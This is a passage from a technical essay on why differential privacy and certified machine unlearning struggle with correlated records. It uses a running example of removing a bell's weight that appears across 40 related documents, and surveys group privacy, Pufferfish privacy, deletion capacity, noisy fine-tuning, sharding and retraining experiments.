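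In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post about the work, Mittal lists calculating the coefficients as an open problem and points out that the method considers only pairs of records. Suppose one document states that the Vellin bell is 200 kilograms heavier than the school bell, and another that the school bell weighs 212 kilograms. Together they show that the Vellin bell weighs 412 kilograms, but comparing each document separately with the article might yield a coefficient close to zero, because neither gives that weight on its own.

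Partial coefficients reduce the effective group size, but they also change what the guarantee compares. Group privacy compares the real training run with one that leaves out all 16 documents, while dependent differential privacy compares it with one in which the article is different and the other documents differ only as far as they depend on it. In the second comparison, a travel guide that mentions the bell in passing stays in the training data with one sentence altered. If the developer deletes the guide, its whole gradient disappears, so it counts as one full record however little of it concerned the bell. A smaller effective group size can therefore help with a guarantee about editing a fact out of documents, but not one about deleting them.

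### Naming the secret

*Pufferfish privacy*, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala also developed, starts from the information to protect instead of the record. As Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016) explain in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, whoever applies it has to specify three things: a set of secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer should be unable to tell apart, and a class Θ of probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. A procedure M is ε-Pufferfish private if, for every listed pair s and s′, every distribution θ in Θ and every output w,

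Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ]

Here X is the dataset, which is now random. The secrets could be "the bell weighs 412 kilograms" and "the bell weighs 398 kilograms". Studying the trained model could then change someone's odds between those two weights by a factor of at most e^ε, however many documents mention the bell. This is close to the "secret-level" protection that Brown and colleagues wanted.

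Song and colleagues give the first general way to achieve it, the *Wasserstein mechanism*, which adds noise to the answer to a numerical query. For each pair of secrets, the mechanism takes the distribution of the true answer under each secret and finds the way of turning one distribution into the other that minimizes the farthest distance any probability moves. W is the largest of these distances over all pairs and all θ, and the noise has scale W/ε.

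"Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data" gives the example of a count of flu cases among four people who infect each other. Group privacy has to allow for all four changing together, so it needs noise of scale 4/ε. Learning whether one particular person has flu moves the distribution of the count by at most 2 here, so noise of scale 2/ε is enough. The paper proves that this maximum shift, W, is never larger than the corresponding figure for group privacy.

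For the bell, however, W might not be any smaller. If the bell weighed 398 kilograms, the foundry's ledger, the cargo list and the newspaper article would presumably all give that figure, and so would every document based on the article. A count of documents that give 412 would fall from 40 to 0, so W would be 40, the same as for group privacy. The method needs less noise when records are loosely related, but reliable documents about the same fact are closely related, even if their authors never read each other's work.

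The Wasserstein mechanism is also expensive to compute. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) notes that calculating the distance for all pairs of secrets will typically not be feasible in practice. Song and colleagues therefore offer a faster method for data whose dependencies form a known network, such as a series of measurements of one person's physical activity. What somebody is doing at 10:30 says a lot about 10:31 but little about the following week. The *Markov quilt mechanism* looks for a set of records, the quilt, that separates the records near the protected one from those further away. For a query that one record can change by at most 1, the noise scale is

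(number of nearby records) / (ε − influence of the protected record on the quilt)

where the influence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the protected record can change the probability of what the quilt contains. The method works only if this is less than ε.

Copies fail that condition. An exact copy always gives 412 if the article gives 412, and never does if the article gives 398, so the influence is infinite. A paraphrase can also fail. Suppose the only possible weights are 412 and 398, and a paraphraser reports the article's figure correctly 99 times in 100. The influence is then ln 99, or about 4.6, which is too large for an ε of 2. Copies and such paraphrases have to count as nearby records, so group privacy applies to them again.

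Song and colleagues also show that if the real distribution isn't in Θ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2Δ, where Δ measures the distance to the closest distribution in Θ, given each secret. Δ is small for a slight error, but it is infinite if something can happen that every distribution in Θ rules out, such as a paraphrase on a site that the developer assumed was independent. Making Θ large enough to include every possibility doesn't help, because then no procedure can be both private and useful. Training also takes thousands of steps, and Pufferfish guarantees don't always add up over repeated computations as those of differential privacy do. The Markov quilt mechanism avoids this problem only under certain conditions, such as using the same quilts each time.

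### Is it a breach at all?

Liu and colleagues wrote that differential privacy assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, one of its inventors, replied in the comments on Mittal's post that it does not. Its guarantee covers only harm that people suffer *because they contributed their data*, as Dwork's story of Mary the smoker illustrates, and it holds however the records are related. If a relative's genome reveals something about yours, your own contribution did not cause the disclosure. McSherry distinguishes data *from* a person, which differential privacy protects, from data *about* a person, which others may hold and may have every right to share. He adds that nobody could verify that records are independent anyway.

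Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, make this argument precise. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes influence Byron's, so his answer reveals something about her. Now suppose somebody intervenes and changes only the answer that Ada hands in. Her genes stay as they were, and so do Byron's genes and his answer. The survey's result can change only through Ada's own entry, and differential privacy limits that change. In symbols, with O for the output, Dᵢ for one person's entry and "do" for an intervention that sets its value,

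Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

Tschantz and colleagues prove that limiting each record's effect on the output, for every possible population, is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε. They make no assumptions about whether records are independent or what an observer knows. They attribute the dispute over whether differential privacy requires independent records to a confusion of causation with correlation. A procedure can limit a record's effect on the output without limiting how much the output reveals about that record.

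The location experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how easily leakage from a publication gets mixed up with what an attacker infers from related records. They attacked noisy cluster centres computed from 6,969 users' locations. An attacker who knew the users' friendships and roughly half of the other users' locations learned more about a target than one who knew everybody else's location but ignored friendships, and more than differential privacy would allow if the records were independent. McSherry asked why the leaked information should be zero when ε is zero, and Changchang Liu answered that it isn't zero for an attacker who knows how the records are related. But with ε = 0 the published centres contain no information about anyone, so whatever the attacker learned in that case must have come from the friends' locations. At least part of the measured leak therefore did not come from the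 publication.

This is a strong defence of differential privacy as a promise to people who contribute data, but it is much less help to a developer who wants a model that cannot supply the weight of the bell. That developer is concerned with changes to the fact itself, which corresponds to Ada's genes rather than her survey answer. Changing Ada's genetic status affects the result through both her entry and Byron's, so the effect can be twice as large, and Tschantz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy does not limit it to ε. The weight of the bell reaches the model through 40 documents, so by the same reasoning the limit is 40ε, the ordinary group bound with δ = 0. The foundry's ledger counts in full here, although it had a coefficient of only 0.2 as a partial copy of the article.

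McSherry's defence also relies on a person who decides whether to contribute. Ada can reasonably say that she isn't responsible for what Byron reveals. But the developer chose to train on both the ledger and the cargo list. It would be odd for the developer to say that the ledger did not cause the model to learn the weight because the model would have learned it from the cargo list anyway. Unlike Ada, the developer can also withhold all 40 documents at once, if somebody can find them.

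### Text without clear boundaries

Brown and colleagues explain why it is difficult to search for a secret in ordinary language. In their example of Alice's divorce, Bob replies to her by asking about the custody of her children. His question doesn't mention a divorce, but anyone who knows when custody disputes arise can infer one. Even a number with a fixed format can appear in words, or a few digits at a time. A search has to recognise all these forms, and some of them only make sense to a reader who knows the people involved.

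Making the record larger brings in some related text, but not all of it. If a developer treated a whole conversation as one record, including the replies, that record would cover Bob's question but not his separate conversation with Charlie. Similarly, if all the pages of the Vellin newspaper's website formed one record, the forum answers and the ledger would still be outside it.

Brown and colleagues also argue that information doesn't become less sensitive just because many people share it. Some people tell their closest secrets to a few friends, while others discuss the same matters in a support group. Companies and governments share confidential information with thousands of employees. There is therefore no number k of people beyond which shared information stops being private. Yet differential privacy gives no strong guarantee for a secret that a whole community discusses. Hazardous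 facts can have the same problem, since a fact that many specialists write about isn't necessarily safe for a model to supply.

### Deletion requests can link records

Deletion requests can also make records related after training. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2023) show that *adaptive* requests, which depend on what an earlier model revealed, can expose a deleted record even if the developer retrains from scratch without it.

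Their simplest example has a dataset of three numbers and a "model" that is their sum. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and an observer wants to know whether the middle number was −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, users ask the developer to delete all the negative numbers. Otherwise, they ask the developer to delete all the positive ones. If the middle number was −1, the sum is −1, so the negative numbers are deleted and the new model is 2. If it was 1, the sum is 1, so the positive numbers are deleted and the new model is −2. In both cases the middle number is gone and the retraining is exact, but an observer who knows the pattern of requests can work out the deleted number from the new model alone.

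Chourasia and Shah extend this to a longer series of requests. They construct an unlearning procedure that has a perfect certificate (ε = 0 and δ = 0) but still lets an attacker who designed the requests identify a deleted record from a single later model. When the tenth request deletes the record, the attacker succeeds more than 99% of the time.

Requests to remove hazardous content are likely to be adaptive, because questioning the model is an obvious way to find out what to delete. Suppose a developer finds that the model outputs the weight of the Vellin bell and, to be safe, deletes every document about bells within 50 kilograms of that weight. The retrained model knows about bells of up to 362 kilograms and of 462 or more, but none in between. Anyone who knows how the developer chose the documents can infer the Vellin bell's weight from the midpoint of the gap, 412 kilograms.

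To prevent this, Chourasia and Shah require that the deletion procedure also be differentially private for the records that *remain*, and they prove that some such protection is necessary. If the deletion guarantee is ε_dd for requests fixed in advance and the privacy guarantee for the remaining records is ε_dp, both measured by Rényi divergence, then the guarantee for adaptive requests is

ε_dd + p × ε_dp

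where p is the number of earlier models that the person making the requests has seen. A developer who examines ten successive models while deciding what to delete therefore adds 10 × ε_dp to the bound.

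## Deleting the whole group at once

Suppose a search has found all 40 documents about the Vellin bell, so the reference model was trained without any record of the bell's weight. The developer can then keep ε fixed, however large the group, but deleting more records means adding more noise, losing accuracy or using more computing time.

### Deletion capacity

Sekhari and colleagues define *deletion capacity* as the largest number of records, m, that a method can unlearn at a given ε and δ while keeping the model's expected error on new data within 0.01 of the lowest possible. This must hold for the worst choice of m records, so 40 copies of one article count the same as 40 unrelated documents.

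Deletion can distort the data, depending on which records are removed. Suppose a model estimates how often a coin lands heads from 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. If somebody has 100 of the heads deleted, perfect retraining gives 400 out of 900, or 44%, although the coin is fair. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a certain fraction of the dataset and stay within the 0.01, even with access to all the remaining records.

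Below that ceiling, the capacity depends on whether the method uses the forget set. With differential privacy, the developer adds noise before anyone knows which records will be deleted, so there must be enough noise to cover any m of them. This allows about n/√d deletions, where n is the number of records and d is the number of model parameters. A method that uses the forget set can delete about n/d^(1/4). Both results are for *convex* loss functions, whose error surface is shaped like a bowl, so training cannot get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

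With 13 billion training sequences and a billion parameters, roughly the scale of VaultGemma, the two formulas give about 400,000 and 70 million deletions, either of which would be more than enough for the bell.

Huang and Canonne give the full formula for methods that store nothing about the training data except the model itself. If α is the permitted excess error, the capacity is, up to a constant factor,

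m ≈ n × ε × α / √(d × ln(1/δ))

and there is a convex problem on which no such method can do better. Their proof uses the k²ρ rule from Bun and Steinke, under which the noise has to grow in proportion to m to keep ε fixed. The excess error then grows in proportion to m as well. With ε = 1, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the constant set to 1, deleting 40 records costs an excess error of about 0.0005, and the 0.01 limit allows about 860 records. The short formula had suggested 400,000. The 860 also have to cover every deletion request the developer ever receives, which is enough for 21 facts with 40 records each.

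### Where the size of the forget set enters

The better method of Sekhari and colleagues uses the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how the error surface curves around the trained weights. When a request arrives, the software computes the gradients of the deleted records and makes one correction, called a Newton step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ × (sum of the deleted records' gradients) / (n − m)

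Here H is the Hessian for the remaining records. The correction approximately cancels the pull of the deleted records. The result can still differ from the retrained weights by up to

2 × M × L² × m² / (λ³ × n²)

and the software adds enough Gaussian noise to hide a difference of that size. L is the maximum length of a gradient, M limits how fast the Hessian changes, and λ is the minimum curvature of the error surface.

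Heinzler and colleagues calculate that without the correction, the old weights can be up to m × L/(n × λ) away from the retrained ones. Doubling the forget set therefore doubles the noise if the developer leaves the weights unchanged, and quadruples it after a Newton step. The Newton step is still far better for small groups because its noise scales with the square of m/n. For 40 records out of 13 billion, m/n is 3 × 10⁻⁹ and its square is about 10⁻¹⁷.

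Heinzler and colleagues show that developers often add more noise than they need. Differential privacy has to hide every record, but an unlearning certificate compares two models that share retained data, so the noise only has to hide what was deleted. They therefore replace the worst-case curvature λ with the curvature that the retained data produce. If this curvature is ten times larger than λ, the noise falls by a factor of 10 without a Newton step and 1,000 with one. They don't address how to compute the curvature efficiently for a large model.

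How low could the error go with the best possible method? Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, prove that it is about

1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2))

up to a factor that depends on how unevenly the error surface curves. The first term is the ordinary error from having only n samples, and the second is the price of deletion. Retraining from scratch achieves 1/n + (m/n)². With a billion parameters the exponential is practically 1 for any ε that a developer would consider, so retraining is about as accurate as any certified method can be. For the bell, the price of deletion is 10⁻¹⁷, against an ordinary error of 8 × 10⁻¹¹. It becomes the larger of the two only above √n, or about 114,000 records.

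Another method can beat retraining only when ε is much larger than d. In that case, the algorithm Regehr and colleagues propose nearly always returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including the forget set. This satisfies the definition, because such a large ε permits almost any difference, but it would be useless for removing a hazardous fact.

In these convex problems, retraining without 40 documents barely reduces accuracy, and the main drawback is the computing time. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) analyses a method that makes repeated passes over the retained data before adding noise. The number of passes depends mainly on the fraction of the data removed, the strength of the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a property of the original solution. ε and δ appear only inside a logarithm, so a much stricter certificate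 requires only a little more computation.

### One request or forty

Deleting the 40 documents in a single request can give a stronger guarantee than deleting them one at a time. Huang and Canonne study deletion in k successive steps, each with its own (ε, δ) certificate. For methods that store only the model and leave it unchanged when there is nothing to delete, they prove a combined guarantee of kε, with δ growing by the same geometric series as in group privacy. Forty separate deletions at ε = 2 therefore end at ε = 80, while a single request for all 40, using a method designed for that many, can keep ε at 2.

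Separate deletions also produce more models to compare. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can expose people who never requested deletion. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, which is 40 thousand. If Alice, who earns 60 thousand, withdraws, the company may have to publish 30 thousand (taking the lower of the two middle values), which is somebody else's salary. The paper also constructs a task that a company can perform once with strong differential privacy. If deletions are allowed, however, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time. The attack works against any method that imitates perfect retraining.

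One remedy, a definition they describe as folklore, requires the original training to be differentially private with parameters small enough to give group privacy for *all* the deleted users together. This is passive unlearning for many records, so there is no second model to compare, but the company has to decide before training how many deletions to allow for, and add enough noise for that many. Cohen and colleagues consider this definition too restrictive, along with the other existing definitions that perfect retraining doesn't satisfy. These definitions rule out even an exact sum, or a bulletin board where people can post a message and later take it down, because others will have seen the message.

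Preventing comparisons between the models from before and after a deletion achieves little for hazardous content. Such a comparison could reveal the bell's weight, but anyone who still has the earlier model can ask it for the weight directly.

### Why the generous figures don't carry over

The figure of 70 million deletions leaves out the properties of the loss function, which can matter more than n and d. With L, M, λ and ε all equal to 1 and the same δ as before, the error bound for the Newton step allows about 3 million deletions, ignoring a further numerical constant. This number is proportional to λ^1.5, so lowering the minimum curvature λ from 1 to 0.001 reduces it to about 100. A developer can raise λ by penalising large weights more heavily, but this pulls the weights away from the values that fit the data best.

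The accuracy results also assume that the n records are independent draws from one distribution, which fifteen copies of a newspaper article are not. The certificate holds without this assumption, but the error is guaranteed to be small only when the assumption is true.

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about four million terabytes, and the software also has to invert the matrix.

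The most basic obstacle is that the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Its error surface has many valleys, and training on slightly different data can end in a different one. The curvature around the old weights doesn't show which one. In some directions the surface may be flat or curve downwards, in which case there is no positive λ to put into the formulas. Sekhari and colleagues left non-convex losses to future work.

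### Certified unlearning for neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents noisy fine-tuning, which requires no assumptions about the loss. The method continues training on the retained records only. It first shrinks the vector of old weights to a length of at most C₀. At every later step it clips the gradient to a length of at most C₁, optionally pulls the weights towards zero, and adds Gaussian noise.

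The proof compares this with the same procedure applied to a model that never saw the forget set. After the shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and each round of noise hides part of the gap. Without the pull towards zero, T steps of size γ are enough for an (ε, δ) certificate if the variance of the noise is

σ² = 9 × ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁ × γ × T)² / (ε² × T)

C₀ limits the distance between *any* two models, so the noise the developer needs doesn't depend on the size of the forget set. It is the same for one document, 40 documents or a tenth of the corpus. This helps with large groups, but it means that deleting even a single record requires as much noise as the worst case.

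Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, deleting a random 10% of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On CIFAR-10, the larger network took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. Reaching 50% took 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. Both accuracies are low for a benchmark with ten categories.

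They also trained a small three-layer network on top of an image model pretrained on public data, and compared their method with DP-SGD, using group privacy to cover the whole forget set. On CIFAR-100, noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes and retraining reached it after 34. DP-SGD never got above 20% in 50 passes, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50. Hiding such a large group in advance evidently reduces accuracy much more than removing its influence when the deletion request arrives.

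It is less clear how much of the old model survives. In the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, the pull towards zero halves the old weights at each of 30 steps, shrinking them to about a billionth of their original size, and every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each weight. Accuracy falls almost to zero and then recovers quickly during ordinary fine-tuning, which they take as a sign that some of the earlier training remains. But with so little left of the old weights, the advantage over retraining may come partly from a better starting point.

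*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason for doubt. The certificate for noisy fine-tuning holds for any two starting points, including the trained model and a set of random weights. If T steps from the trained model reliably produce a good classifier, T steps from random weights must do so nearly as often. That would be a way to retrain from scratch in T steps, so unlearning would be no faster than the best retraining. Dolgova and Stich describe this as a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because the argument assumes that a slightly weaker performance guarantee takes about as long to reach as the original one.

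The noise also does more damage in larger models. It is added to every weight, so its total length is about σ × √d in a model with d weights, while the clipped gradient stays the same length. At the same σ, the noise in a model with a billion weights would be about 220 times as long as in one with 20,000. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

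Their method divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so that the rest of the network stays intact at each step. It also replaces 2C₀ with an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are. When they deleted one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86.1% for retraining, which took 46 minutes.

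The second change makes the calculation depend on the forget set again. Deleting more records alters more training steps, which can move the retrained model further from the original, and Dolgova and Stich say that developers must estimate this distance again whenever the kind of deletion changes substantially. They estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, with and without the deleted data. For a large language model, even one such pair would take more compute than the retraining that the method is meant to avoid. The certificate holds only if the estimate is right. The largest network whose size they give has 4.4 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as VaultGemma.

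### Retraining in shards

A developer can avoid noise entirely by reducing the computation that retraining requires. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, which divides the training data into S parts, called *shards*, and trains a separate model on each. The developer combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) explains that this is exact unlearning. The guarantee is ε = 0 and δ = 0 for a group of any size, so deleting a larger group takes more computation but does not weaken the guarantee.

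That cost rises quickly if the group is scattered. With random placement, a given record misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and all k records miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

| Records (k) | 20 shards | 100 shards | 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 10 | 8 (40%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
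| 40 | 17 (87%) | 33 (33%) | 39 (4%) |
| 60 | 19 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 58 (6%) |

With 20 shards, SISA avoids 95% of the work of retraining when one document about the bell is deleted, but only 13% when all 40 are. SISA also divides each shard into slices and stores a copy of the model before adding each slice, so that retraining can resume from the last copy trained without the deleted data. This also helps less with a large group, because the more of the group's records a shard contains, the earlier the first one is likely to appear.

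Using 1,000 shards would reduce the work to 4%, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the text. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that sharding preserves accuracy on simple tasks, but that complex tasks need additional techniques, such as starting from a model trained on other data. Writing fluent text is surely a complex task. If the starting model's training data include the bell's weight, retraining the shard models won't remove that fact.

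The alternative is to put related records in the same shard. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the standard sharding method, which assigns records at random because it assumes no knowledge of future deletion requests. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes an improvement in which developers who know in advance which records people are more likely to want deleted put those records together, so that fewer shards need retraining. If all 40 documents about the bell were in one of 20 shards, deleting them would take 5% of the computation of a full retraining, the same as deleting one.

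To arrange this, the developer would have to know before training that the 40 documents belong together. Software that groups similar texts could put the copies and edited reposts in one shard, but would probably not connect them with the foundry's ledger. Documents also contain more than one fact. A travel guide that mentions the bell may also describe the lighthouse and the ferry, and it can't share a shard with every other document about each of them.

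Even with a perfect arrangement, only one of the 20 models would learn the bell's weight, so a majority vote would usually lose it before anyone asked for its deletion. The same would happen to every harmless fact the developer grouped this way. The developer could group only the documents about hazardous facts, but anyone who could identify those documents before training could leave them out.

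## Deleting only some of the copies

A developer who finds and deletes only some of the 40 documents about the Vellin bell can still obtain a valid certificate, because the reference model is trained on the rest. The likelihood that the model can state the bell's weight after the deletion depends on how many documents remain and how readily a model learns from them.

### Untraining and unlearning

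Triantafillou and colleagues, who would reserve the word *unlearning* for removing a whole behaviour or concept, use *untraining* for removing the effect of having trained on a particular forget set S. In unlearning, S may contain only some examples of the behaviour. They write S^full for the complete set of training records that show the behaviour, so for the bell's weight S^full is the group of 40 documents. The two goals have different reference models:

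- Untraining should give a model that is statistically indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S).
- Unlearning should give one that is indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S^full).

If S contains every record in S^full, the two goals are the same. Otherwise, a procedure can fully achieve the first goal and still fail at the second. Despite its name, the standard definition of certified unlearning describes untraining.

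The goals also need different tests. Researchers often check a deletion with a *membership inference attack*, a method for inferring whether a given record was in the training data. If the attack fails on the 25 copies and reposts of the Vellin newspaper article, that is evidence that untraining succeeded. The model may still give the bell's weight when asked, so Triantafillou and colleagues consider this test inappropriate when the goal is to remove dangerous behaviour.

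### What a certificate requires of the model

Suppose that each document about the bell independently has an 18% chance of teaching the model the weight. The model fails to learn it only if all k documents fail, so the probability that it can state the weight is

P(k) = 1 − e^(−k/5)

This curve is only an illustration. Real models can start more slowly, as Pythia-410m did in the experiments by Che and colleagues. But the curve flattens once there are many copies, which is the property that matters most here.

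With all 40 documents in the training data, the model outputs the weight in 99.97% of training runs. Deleting one document reduces this to 99.96%. Deleting the 25 copies and reposts leaves 15 documents and lowers the rate to 95%. If a search finds 36 of the 40 documents, deleting them still leaves a rate of 55%.

These rates are for the reference model, and the certificate requires the unlearned model's rates to stay close to them. After 25 documents are deleted, the reference model fails to state the weight in 5% of runs. With ε = 2, the unlearned model can fail at most e² times as often, or in 37% of runs (ignoring δ), so it must state the weight in at least 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other deletions, using whichever direction of the inequality gives the stricter bound.

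| Documents deleted | Documents left | Reference model states the weight | Minimum for a certified model, ε = 2 | Minimum for a certified model, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| 25 | 15 | 95% | 63% | 94% |
| 30 | 10 | 86% | 12% | 85% |
| 36 | 4 | 55% | 7% | 50% |
| 39 | 1 | 18% | 2% | 16% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A stricter certificate works against a developer who wants to remove the fact, because it requires the model to stay closer to a reference model that has learned the weight. If the developer deleted 25 documents and produced a model that never stated the weight, that model would fail the certificate for any δ below 0.95.

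### Why more copies make each one easier to certify

The influence of a single record on what a model knows has a standard measure, the *counterfactual memorisation score*, which Feldman introduced in 2020. For a training example with input xᵢ and correct output yᵢ, Triantafillou and colleagues give it as

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D answers yᵢ to xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on D without example i answers yᵢ to xᵢ]

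Here the input is a question about the bell's weight, and the output is 412 kilograms. On the illustrative curve, the score of one document in a group of k is P(k) − P(k − 1).

| Documents in the group | Model states the weight | Score of each document | Deletions needed to bring the rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 0.08 | 2 (40%) |
| 10 | 86% | 0.03 | 7 (70%) |
| 20 | 98% | 0.004 | 17 (85%) |
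| 40 | 99.97% | 0.00007 | 37 (93%) |
| 80 | over 99.99% | 0.00000002 | 77 (96%) |

Each extra copy reduces the score of every document by 18%. On this one question, a developer who deletes a single document from a group of 40 can leave the model unchanged and still meet the certificate's condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00008. In a group of 80, a δ of 0.00000003 is enough. Extra copies therefore make it easier to certify the removal of any one copy, but they also mean the developer has to find more copies before the model forgets anything.

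Triantafillou and colleagues point out that, in general, leaving the model unchanged achieves untraining if the forget set contains only examples with very low scores. Unlearning, however, would need a large change. They also use a related measure, *cross-influence*, which is how much training on one example changes the model's answer to another. For instance, training on the newspaper article affects how well the model predicts the foundry's ledger. Unlearning has to remove the combined cross-influence of all of S^full, which can be large even if each record contributes almost nothing.

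A certified deletion method can add less noise when the deleted record had little influence on the model. Most certified methods add enough noise to hide the most influential record possible. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) instead adjusts the noise to the record in the request. During training, the method measures how far that record's gradient moves the weights at each step and adds up these distances. When the request arrives, it trains for some further steps on the retained data, with noise proportional to the total.

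They prove this for smooth convex losses if the original training had no noise. For noisy training, their proof covers only ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They tested the noisy version on 38,400 small patches of indoor photographs, with a model that estimates how far away each patch is. The median record needed one-eleventh of the uniform noise level that covers every record, and 98.9% of records needed at most half of it.

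A very small ridge regression shows what this implies for copies. The model has a single weight θ, its training data are k copies of the number 412, and the penalty has strength 5. Training minimises

k × ½(θ − 412)² + 5 × ½θ²

which gives θ = 412k/(k + 5). With one copy, θ is 69, and deleting that copy moves it to 0. With 40 copies θ is 366, and deleting one moves it only to 365.

A record's gradient is proportional to the model's error on it. By the end of training, that error is 343 with one copy but only 46 with 40, so deleting one of the 40 requires less noise than deleting a lone copy. The certificate also counts earlier steps, but gives them less weight. For a group, the certificate uses the length of the summed gradients. Identical copies have parallel gradients, so the 40 errors add up to about 1,830, more than five times the 343 for a lone copy. This makes deleting all 40 harder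 to certify than deleting a lone copy.

Nobody has yet extended these certificates to deep networks. Benarroch and colleagues describe controlling the influence of individual records there as the main obstacle.

### Retraining without the exact text

Retraining from scratch is the most direct way to find out what partial deletion achieves, since it produces the reference model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, for language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The smallest model did so for 76,648 documents and the largest for 175,813.

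The team next filtered these 50-token sequences out of the training data and trained new models from scratch. The weakest filter deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens. Two stronger filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared at least 20 or at least 10 consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence, and the strongest lowered that threshold to 5.

The new models could still complete up to 40% of the removed sequences word for word after exact filtering, and about 1% after five-token filtering. These proportions were fairly stable across model sizes.

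Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text resembling a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Small differences had let these near-duplicates escape the filter. With stronger filters, the survivors were less often meaningful passages, such as famous quotations, and more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue such a pattern without having seen that particular sequence. Three further checks supported this explanation. In one, a separately trained GPT-2 model could complete more of the sequences that survived strong filtering, although its training data were different. The team found no case in which a model had creatively reconstructed a text without similar passages or an obvious pattern to draw on.

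The 40% figure is more relevant to deleting a fact, because a request that lists exact copies works like the exact filter. The 1% figure doesn't show that a model has lost the fact, because the experiment tested only whether a model could reproduce wording, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Five-token filtering would remove the reposts of the newspaper article, but the foundry's ledger might share no five consecutive tokens with the article and so stay in the data.

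In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-match test as one of ten experiments in a single training run. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about six times as much text as in the earlier test. They removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 memorised sequences, and the model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorised sequences they found were software licences and website boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. These variants may explain why the figure is so much higher than 40%, although the larger training set may also have contributed.

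Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from a group of records even if none of them contains a long piece of it. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters that the models were unlikely to have seen, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one method, they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, so no version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original when every second token was random. Cutting the text into short chunks worked much less well. Larger models generally did better, which suggests that searches based on shared wording will miss more of the relevant records as models improve.

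### Altered images and paraphrases

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which they knew exactly which records were related. Each of their three image datasets had 500 pictures, including three targets and five altered versions of each target. They altered the targets by blacking out 5% to 30% of the small blocks in the picture, depending on the dataset.

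They then deleted a target, retrained the model from scratch and used an attack that reconstructs training images from a model's weights. The attack could no longer recover the target when the dataset contained no altered versions of it, but when it did, the reconstruction still closely resembled the target. Deleting all five altered versions as well prevented this, and on one dataset reduced accuracy by only 0.5% compared with deleting the target alone.

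These models were trained on so few images that they probably memorised an unusual amount about each one. Still, the team used full retraining, so no weakness in an approximate deletion method can explain the result.

The text experiment is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues took 50 question-and-answer pairs from a safety dataset, had a language model write 50 paraphrases of each, and added 2,450 other pairs, for 5,000 in total. They fine-tuned several models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on these data. Retraining required too much computation, so they compared eight approximate methods, including *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the text to forget. They measured success by how much the models' wording overlapped with the original answers.

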